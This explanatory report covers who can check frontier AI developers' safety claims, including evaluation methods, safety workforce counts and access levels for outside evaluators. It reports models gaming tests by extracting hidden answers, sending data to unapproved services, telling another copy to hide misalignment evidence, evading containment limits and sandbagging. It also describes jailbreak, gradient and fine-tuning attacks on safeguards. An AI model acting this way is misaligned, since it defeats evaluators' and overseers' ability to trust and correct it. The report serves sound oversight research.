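# Who can check frontier AI safety claims: the size of the field, outside access and third-party audits

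## What a safety claim is and what checking one takes

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. When it releases a model, it usually publishes safety claims, which are statements that a model or practice keeps a named risk below a named level. For example, it may claim that the model cannot help anyone design a new biological weapon, or that the model's filters will stop criminals from using it to break into computers. Governments, customers and the public rely on these claims, but very few of them can test one, because testing takes technical skill and access to things the developer owns.

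### Where developers make their claims

Most readers first meet a safety claim in a system card, a report on test results that a developer publishes alongside a new model. Cards vary widely. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies sometimes mentioned a test but withheld the result. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a 2026 story by the American public broadcaster NPR, Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce calls transparency in the field "quite poor overall right now".

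A safety framework is a policy in which a developer states in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without further protection. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares a dozen companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies share capability thresholds, limits on deployment, conditions for halting a release, and security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

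Risk reports are longer arguments, with evidence, about how much risk a developer's models pose, and one report can cover several models. The three kinds of document depend on one another. Anthropic defines its thresholds in a framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model above or below those thresholds, and refers the reader to the company's August 2026 risk report for the danger that the model might act against its makers' wishes. Someone checking one sentence in the card may therefore have to look up a definition in the framework and the evidence in the risk report.

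### What the claims assert

The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card contains all three of the usual forms of claim.

One kind of safety claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). It reasons that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Such claims are hard to check because a model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or stopped too soon. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and checking a claim that an ability is absent mostly means checking how well the testers did this.

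When a model clearly has the ability, the developer claims instead that its safeguards work. Opus 5.5 matches or beats Anthropic's earlier models on many of the company's cyber tests, so its safety depends heavily on the filters around it. Anthropic says these are about as robust as those on its model Claude Fable 5.1, and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its restrictions). The evidence for such a claim is failed attacks, and its strength depends on who attacked, for how long, and how much they knew about the defences.

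The hardest claim to establish is that the model does not pursue aims of its own. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment as low. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) cites an automated behavioural audit that runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, on which Opus 5.5 scored better than any earlier model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in a containment test, the model tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

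A model may, however, recognise a simulation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence against one specific fear, that current systems game their tasks to serve some very long-term goal.

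Ratings of this kind also change. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low"; two months later it rated that of Opus 5.5 "low". In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published between the two, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. An outside reader can see that the rating changed but cannot redo the judgement behind it.

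### Four ways to check

In late September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a document at the White House promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. That phrase could mean at least four jobs, which require different people.

In an external evaluation, people outside the developer test a model's abilities or behaviour. This requires engineers who can build tasks and elicit a model's best work, specialists in the danger at issue (such as virologists or professional hackers), and people willing to read through what the model did. The reading matters because a tester who relies only on a script's output could publish a misleading result. When METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, through its software tasks, the model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate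 the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR declined to treat any of these as a robust measurement.

Evaluators can also re-run the developer's own tests. This takes less test design but more cooperation from the developer, because evaluators need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges that these are often difficult to get.

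The reviewer of a risk report traces each conclusion back to its evidence and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions, but does little or no testing. For example, the reviewer might ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only a grasp of general microbiology. This takes the skills of a good scientific referee who also knows the relevant area of risk. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes two reviews of the August 2026 report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one, from November, on the risks of automated research. Reading cannot catch mistakes that emerge only when somebody runs the test, a limit the Frontier Model Forum describes for reviews of method.

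An incident investigation works back from something that went wrong to its causes. The investigator has to reconstruct from logs what an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) did and in what order, then work out what in its training or instructions led it to do so. This takes forensic and security skills, which someone excellent at designing tests may lack. In July 2026 METR set out the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might require. By October METR was warning that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If they have, the investigator must first check whether the logs are reliable.

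In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. The audit covers the organisation as well as its models, so auditors read internal documents, interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own policies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a step in this direction, a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as an entity. Unlike accountants, however, auditors of frontier developers have no settled rules to check against, and people still disagree about what those rules should be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrow systems and were largely written before frontier models arrived.

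### Why the evidence is inside the company

Much of the effort in this field has gone into testing models shortly before their public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) criticizes this focus. METR argues that testing before sale makes sense for cars and children's toys because their main risk falls on the consumer, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer merely possesses it or uses it internally. Thieves may steal the weights, a risk that METR notes pre-release testing does little to address. Someone inside the company may misuse the model, or the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, with access to the company's own systems.

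If METR is right, the models that most need checking are ones that outsiders cannot access and may not know exist. Even when a model is close to release, the public version is often the wrong one to test. If a model refuses to discuss explosives, evaluators learn little about what information it could provide on them, so they ask for versions with the restrictions removed. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

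Training records matter because a model's good behaviour has more than one possible explanation. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning traces are among the best places to look for bad intentions. If a developer punishes a model in training for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and still misbehave. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company did not train against these traces. An outsider with only the finished model would struggle to confirm this, but could do so with the records of the training runs. Outsiders need separate permission to see the raw traces, which OpenAI supplied to METR for the evaluation.

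Developers also have logs of internal use. Their staff use new models heavily for real work, which reveals behaviour that artificial tests would not provoke. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol respond to coding tasks taken from its employees. In about one task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. An outsider running a few dozen tests could easily miss behaviour this rare.

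OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found the disclosure reassuring, since a company that catches overt misbehaviour would probably catch worse. But it noted that a later model might misbehave less either because its developer had fixed the problem or because the model had learned to evade monitoring. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot show which explanation is right without deep access to internal systems.

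Developers have decent reasons to hold this material back. Traces and training records reveal trade secrets, and each outsider who receives them is another target for thieves. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can also grant different levels of access, from a chat window to the model's weights.

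### One sentence from a system card

Anthropic states in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development" in its own research. If AI doubled the speed at which a company builds AI, dangerous abilities might arrive before the safety work was ready, so Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration.

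The card's next sentence reports that external testing gave consistent findings. METR (2026) describes its part in that testing, an unpaid assessment of whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, with access over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off, and METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. "Consistent" is a fair description of the result but a weak claim, because tests of what a model can do on five tasks give only indirect evidence about how fast a company's research is progressing.

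Ability tests have become a poorer guide in any case. Reviewing the card for the previous model, thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the results to separate them. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The weight therefore falls on Anthropic's internal measures. To test the sentence, an outsider would need:

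- Anthropic's working definitions: what it counts as "pace", which period it takes as the baseline, and how many months make an acceleration "sustained".
- The internal measures in full, as a series that goes back to the time before staff relied on AI, with any that the company tried and dropped.
- Figures for staff and computing power over the same period, since a company that hires people and buys chips speeds up without any help from AI.
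- Logs of how researchers used Claude. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many programmers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which spoils measures based on time per task, and mentions automated analysis of the transcripts as an alternative.
- Knowledge of which models the staff used, including any that Anthropic had not released.
- Interviews with researchers who are free to contradict the official figure.
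- People who know what progress in AI research looks like from close up, and a statistician who can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.
- Enough time, and the right to publish the answer if it turns out to be that the sentence is wrong.

Anthropic can grant most of the items on that list, but one of them concerns people, who may also be scarce. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private checkers, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, observed that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. Even when experts are available, they may not get enough time with a model. The biology evaluator SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a model called Astra and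 received four, although a voluntary standard in the field says twenty or more are often necessary.

A shortage of experts and a shortage of access need different remedies. Training more experts takes money and some years. A contract or a law can open a company's records much sooner, but that only helps if someone competent is available to read them. Which remedy to put first therefore depends on whether expertise or access is scarcer.

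## Counting the people who work on AI safety

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, so anyone counting them has to estimate organisation by organisation. Stephen McAleese did this in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He estimates that about 600 people work on technical AI safety, which is research into making AI systems safe or finding out whether they are, and about 500 on non-technical AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. His figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

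Only some of these 1,100 people could check a developer's safety claim. We can better estimate how many if we know how McAleese arrived at his figures.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese made what he calls an intuitive guess for each organisation, based on its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. This method is less reliable for a company like Google DeepMind, which does not say how many safety staff it has, than for a nonprofit that lists all three of its employees on its website. For the big developers, he used their research agendas and papers to estimate how many people worked full-time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He estimated 30 for Google DeepMind, but a commenter thought the safety team there had more than 40.

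The post contains three different totals for the technical side. The rows of McAleese's table add up to 629. Removing the 25 people at three groups that had closed by 2025 leaves 604, which he rounds to 600. The total printed at the foot of the table is 645. That figure is probably left over from an earlier version, because a reader had pointed out that Apart Research appeared twice with different numbers, and McAleese said he would delete the duplicate. The non-technical side has a smaller mismatch, with 500 in the text and 489 in the table. These differences hardly matter because every entry is a guess.

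The growth rates are a bigger problem. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the years from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. For past headcounts, he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it is now, so Google DeepMind counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The groups in his table that existed by 2015 add up to 56 people, more than half of them at Google DeepMind. A commenter who was around at the time guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. The field grew by about 27% a year over the following decade if it had 56 people in 2015, or about 35% if it had 30.

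The comparison with 2022 is also flawed, because part of the increase comes from McAleese finding groups he had missed the first time. Going from 300 to 600 people in three years means growth of about 26% a year. But the groups in the new table that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 people, and growth from 386 to 604 is only about 16% a year. That rate is too low if the older groups have expanded since 2022, as some surely have.

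One commenter compared the 21% with an estimate that capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful, grows by 30–40% a year, and inferred that safety research is growing more slowly. This may well be true, but McAleese's curve is poor evidence for it because his assumption about past sizes lowers the 21% figure.

As a cross-check on the non-technical side, McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022. By 2025 there were more than 300. Adding a label to a profile is easy, so I read these figures as a sign of interest in the subject more than as a count of jobs.

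The non-technical list mixes think tanks, campaign groups and civil servants, and its largest entry is the European AI Office, with 50 people. Only one organisation on the list, AI Lab Watch, has the label "watchdog", and McAleese counts one person there.

### Where the 604 people work

The table below groups McAleese's 2025 figures for technical staff by type of employer, with each figure as a share of 604.

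| Employer | Technical safety FTEs | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 6.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 5.0% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2.5% |
| Meta | 5 | 0.8% |
| **Four developers** | **90** | **14.9%** |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 50 | 8.3% |
| METR | 31 | 5.1% |
| Apollo Research | 19 | 3.1% |
| **Three evaluators** | **100** | **16.6%** |
| Everyone else | 414 | 68.5% |

McAleese lists only three groups under evaluations: METR, Apollo Research (a London organisation that tests models for deception) and AISI, which is part of the British government. Of their 100 people, 50 work at AISI and 50 at the two independent evaluators.

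The other 414 people are spread across many groups. More than half of the active groups in the table have five people or fewer, and many do work that has little to do with checking a company's claims. For example, MATS, which McAleese puts at 20 people, trains new researchers, and several small groups work on the mathematical theory of agents. Others do more relevant work, including Transluce (15), Redwood Research (10) and Goodfire (29), which studies the internal workings of models.

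### A count four times as large

Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) looked only at the developers. They declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to work them out from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to the full column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most about 3.4%.

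Olson meant the number to look small, but it is more than four times McAleese's 90. Olson's count includes xAI instead of Meta, and the two counts were made some months apart, with hiring in between. McAleese also puts policy staff on his other list. Adding the ten he lists at OpenAI and the ten at Google DeepMind raises his total to 110.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from definitions. McAleese looked for teams that spend all their time advancing technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai looked for anyone who might be making AI safe for people to use, including security staff and people who try to stop chatbots from worsening a user's psychosis. It also included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws). For Anthropic, the only company with a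 figure in both counts, McAleese's figure is 40 and Glass.ai's is 119.

Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that her numbers were too low. Anthropic said that it spreads safety work across its main teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. None of the three gave its own number, so outsiders cannot check even a fact as basic as the size of a safety team.

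The share of technical safety staff who work for the developers also depends on the definition used. On McAleese's figures, it is about 15%. Using Glass.ai's count of 373 for the companies that both sources cover raises it to about 42%. This substitution is crude because it mixes a wide definition with a narrow one, but it suggests that a large part of the field may already work for the companies whose claims need checking.

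Another way to measure the companies' effort is to look at their publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reviews every item on the OpenAI and Anthropic blogs and in Google DeepMind's publications index to calculate the share that concerns safety. This share reflects only what companies choose to publish, so it would miss a safety team whose work stays internal.

### Who is missing

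Several commenters on McAleese's post thought he had missed a lot of people. One noticed that his estimates for past years keep going up. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, and by 2025 he had raised that estimate to more than 100. The commenter argued that if he always discovers people some years after they start, he is probably undercounting the present by 50–100%, which would put the true figure for 2025 at roughly 900 to 1,200.

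McAleese found this a good observation but gave a second reason for the revisions. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, so switching to constant sizes raised the estimates for early years without any new information. The undercount is therefore probably smaller than the commenter's sum implies, though it is unlikely to be zero. McAleese names another source of error, which is staff at the large developers who work on safety some of the time.

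His lists have obvious gaps. The technical list includes only one Chinese research group, at Peking University. Neither list includes SecureBio or any university researcher whose group does not present itself as a safety group. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours says several thousand people work on AI safety, which is plausible under a broad enough definition.

These corrections have little effect on the count of people who can independently check safety claims. The missing people mostly work inside developers, in universities or in other specialisms, whereas independent evaluators are few, well known and keen to list their staff. Even if there were 3,000 safety researchers rather than 600, there would be few independent evaluators beyond the 50 at METR and Apollo.

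### From safety research to evaluation

A person can work on AI safety without being able to check the claims in a system card. A theorist may never have run a large model, and a policy researcher may know the safety frameworks well but be unable to tell whether a test was badly set up. Evaluation teams need people who have worked with frontier models long enough to notice when a result looks wrong.

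Checking AI safety claims also requires people who can invent methods, because the existing ones are weak. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford University who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that the field has not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Results can vary for more reasons when the test covers a full system instead of a single model, and for more still when several agents act together. A new recruit can learn an established test in a few weeks, but it takes an experienced researcher to see that the test no longer works and to design another.

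Experience of this kind is harder to count than staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes hiring researchers from top PhD programmes and moving some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. New PhDs, however able, have usually not seen a frontier training run from inside a lab. Anthropic, by contrast, employs many researchers who spent years on safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or universities.

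Other skills are plentiful outside the field. Evaluators with money can hire some of the many virologists, professional hackers and statisticians, but the work can be very expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. Models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws on the exploit market, where each costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him.

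Some evaluation businesses can therefore grow fast. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models perform tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC (2026) reports. But people who can measure how well a model does an industry's work cannot necessarily judge whether it is hiding what it can do.

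### Why experts move to the developers

The developers want the same people and can pay them far more. Fortune (2024) reported pay packages of up to $10 million for experienced AI researchers and engineers. The pay gap extends beyond engineers. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas, who left academic jobs for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin, who went to Google DeepMind. Median pay for American professors in philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

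Hashim suggests in his newsletter that access may tempt outside experts to join AI companies even more than money does. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued when he joined OpenAI that decisions made out of public view inside the companies will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise, and that people have to join the companies to see them. If he is right, the shortages of access and expertise make each other worse. As long as the best evidence is inside the companies, the people most able to judge it have a good reason to work there, and they lose their independence when they do.

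People also leave the developers, which could in principle give evaluators the experience they lack. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Within a year, according to Mint, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. But Leike went to Anthropic to do what Fortune called basically the same job, so his skills remained unavailable to anyone outside the industry.

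Departures continued in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its models, left and then criticised the company's culture in an article for The Atlantic, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Robinson knows how OpenAI puts its safety claims together, and few people outside AI developers have that kind of knowledge.

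In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers believe the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak and Balesni told the press they thought the company had objected to how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators depend on company staff to explain what the records mean, and fewer staff will do so if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

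### Money and ties

Until recently, evaluators could plausibly say that they lacked money. METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes a $38 million award shared with RAND, an American research institute, of which about $17 million was for METR. According to CNBC, METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

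Other nonprofits that study AI have also raised substantial funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI tracks trends in the industry and builds benchmarks, so its work overlaps with that of the evaluators, and it may compete with them for staff.

METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff when CNBC wrote about it that autumn. The new commitments of $71 million come to more than $1.4 million for each of them, though the money may have to last several years. For METR, at least, finding people now looks harder than finding funds. But paying seven researchers the highest salaries that Fortune reported would use up all the money, so METR cannot simply outbid the developers.

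The demands on these few people are growing. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire to carry out assessments inside the company. By McAleese's count, those four had 94 technical staff in 2025. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is committing six people for four months, which would be almost a third of the staff McAleese recorded for Apollo. METR has six people assigned to Anthropic. A handful of projects like these at only two developers could occupy most of the field's independent evaluators.

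Evaluators and developers also have long-standing ties, partly because people change jobs within a small field. Beth Barnes worked on alignment at OpenAI before founding METR, while Korbak moved to OpenAI from AISI and Balesni from Apollo. Evaluators come to understand the companies through such careers, and a rule against them would exclude many of the most capable people. But they also mean that an evaluator may be judging the work of former colleagues or a future employer.

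METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It is funded mainly by grants from foundations and individuals, and earns a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests and also uses for its own research and engineering. One of its funders, AISI, is also an evaluator.

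By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive a fair market price from the parties they work for, as they would in a mature industry. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor who publishes an unfavourable finding will lose future work.

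Refusing payment removes that worry, but evaluators still depend on companies for access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and restricted connections to the same cause. Axios found that testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and that some now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, a limit that hiring more staff would not change.

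## How much an outsider must see: access levels and assurance levels

An evaluator may have a month with a model and still see only its answers. Two papers published in January 2026 propose scales of what outsiders get to see. One grades the access evaluators have when they test a model for dangerous abilities, and the other grades how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves. Both build on a 2024 argument that questioning a model is not enough to audit it properly.

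### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms from software testing. With black-box access, evaluators write inputs and study the outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they have full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (calculations of how a small change would alter the output), and they can fine-tune it (train it further). The paper adds outside-the-box access, which covers the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

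The main weakness of black-box testing is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive. Evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and a model that passes all their tests can still fail on an input they didn't think of. They also can't test the product's components separately. If it refuses to describe a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If it comes only from the filter, someone who gets past the filter may get the description. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

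Evaluators with white-box access can use gradients to search for failures. Gradients show which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, so a program can improve an attack step by step. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such programs on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to write one. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model to test whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

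Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to conservative and liberal users. With only the outputs, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't. With access to the activations, the auditor could train a simple program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally. This isn't conclusive, because the program may be too crude, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are still immature.

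*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing shows how a system would behave in practice, doesn't depend on any theory of what happens inside the model, and carries fewer risks than stronger kinds of access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Black-box access works well for a product on public sale, but less well for a model that can recognise a test or one that staff use internally with the filters off.

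### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose evaluators give a model 300 tasks and it behaves well on all of them. Call the chance that it fails on any one task p. The chance of n clean results in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a value of p is too high to be plausible if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest plausible failure rate is therefore the solution of

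(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n tests find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 tests the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so the tests can't rule out 10,000 failures in a million uses of the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed a rare failure of this kind, misbehaving in about one coding task in 400. At that rate, an outsider running 300 tasks has a 47% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, and needs to run about 1,200 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

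The 3/n bound also depends on some generous assumptions:

- The tests are independent. If the 300 tasks are really 30 scenarios with ten wordings each, the evaluators may have only 30 tests' worth of evidence, and the bound rises to almost 10%.
- The graders notice every failure. If they catch half, the bound doubles to 2%.
- The tasks resemble real use, and the model behaves the same way in both.
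- Failures happen by chance. A criminal looking for a jailbreak keeps trying until a prompt works, so a low average failure rate says little about how well safeguards hold up under attack.

Evaluators can lower the bound on the failure rate by running more tests, but getting it down to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. If one person spent a minute reading each transcript, it would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

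The developer's records of real use would help more. A random sample of 30,000 logged sessions with no failures bounds the failure rate at one in 10,000, and nobody has to argue about whether the tasks were realistic. To find out how often a model gives a particular forbidden answer, black-box evaluators have to ask repeatedly and count. Grey-box evaluators, who can see the model's word probabilities, can calculate the rate directly, at least for a short answer. White-box attacks don't improve the bound, but they test how the model copes with someone trying to make it fail, which the formula leaves out.

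### Three levels of access

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it. The paper separates three dimensions of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

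| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: query the model before release, including a version without safety training; read its raw reasoning; switch filters on and off | Grey-box: fine-tune on the evaluators' own data; see word probabilities and filter responses | White-box: see and change activations; use gradients; inspect the filters directly |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the model's standing instructions; brief statements about internal tests; how the filters work and perform | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings for tools and data access | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; exact filter thresholds |
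| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation |

At AL1, evaluators can find obvious dangers and get some idea of the worst case from the version without safety training, but their results still depend heavily on how well they prompt. At AL2, fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed, and knowing how the filters respond lets evaluators aim their attacks. At AL3, they can look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

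The security risk also rises with each level. An evaluator at AL1 could misuse the version without safety training, for example to plan a cyberattack. The word probabilities available at AL2 can reveal design secrets such as the size of a model's internal layers. A skilled attacker might be able to reconstruct parts of the model using the activations and gradients available at AL3. Giving evaluators more time mostly adds work for the developer, whose staff have to supervise them for longer. It may also delay a release, or the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators test the wrong version.

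Charnock and colleagues argue that more access on one dimension cannot make up for too little on another. An evaluator with the full training data but only black-box access may still miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, about its work with American and British government testers, similarly says that sustained collaboration lets outside teams find more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation does.

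The paper matches AL1 to the EU code's term "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. Despite the "best practice" label, even good companies often give outside evaluators less than the 20 days AL1 requires. Evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had four with Astra. The paper also isn't quite consistent about time. It describes AL1 as allowing too little time to design new tests, but elsewhere treats 20 days as long enough to do so.

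Developers have sometimes gone further on model access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government testers several versions of their filters, along with filter scores, design details and known weaknesses. Companies have also offered fine-tuning and word probabilities. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is clearly within reach, and they are probably right, but they combine examples of access that companies gave on separate occasions and don't identify any evaluator who had all of it at once. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

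Access labels vary between sources. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data as grey-box. Anthropic has a separate scheme with three tiers. Readers therefore learn little from a system card that mentions "grey-box access" unless it also lists what the evaluators could do.

### From the model to the company

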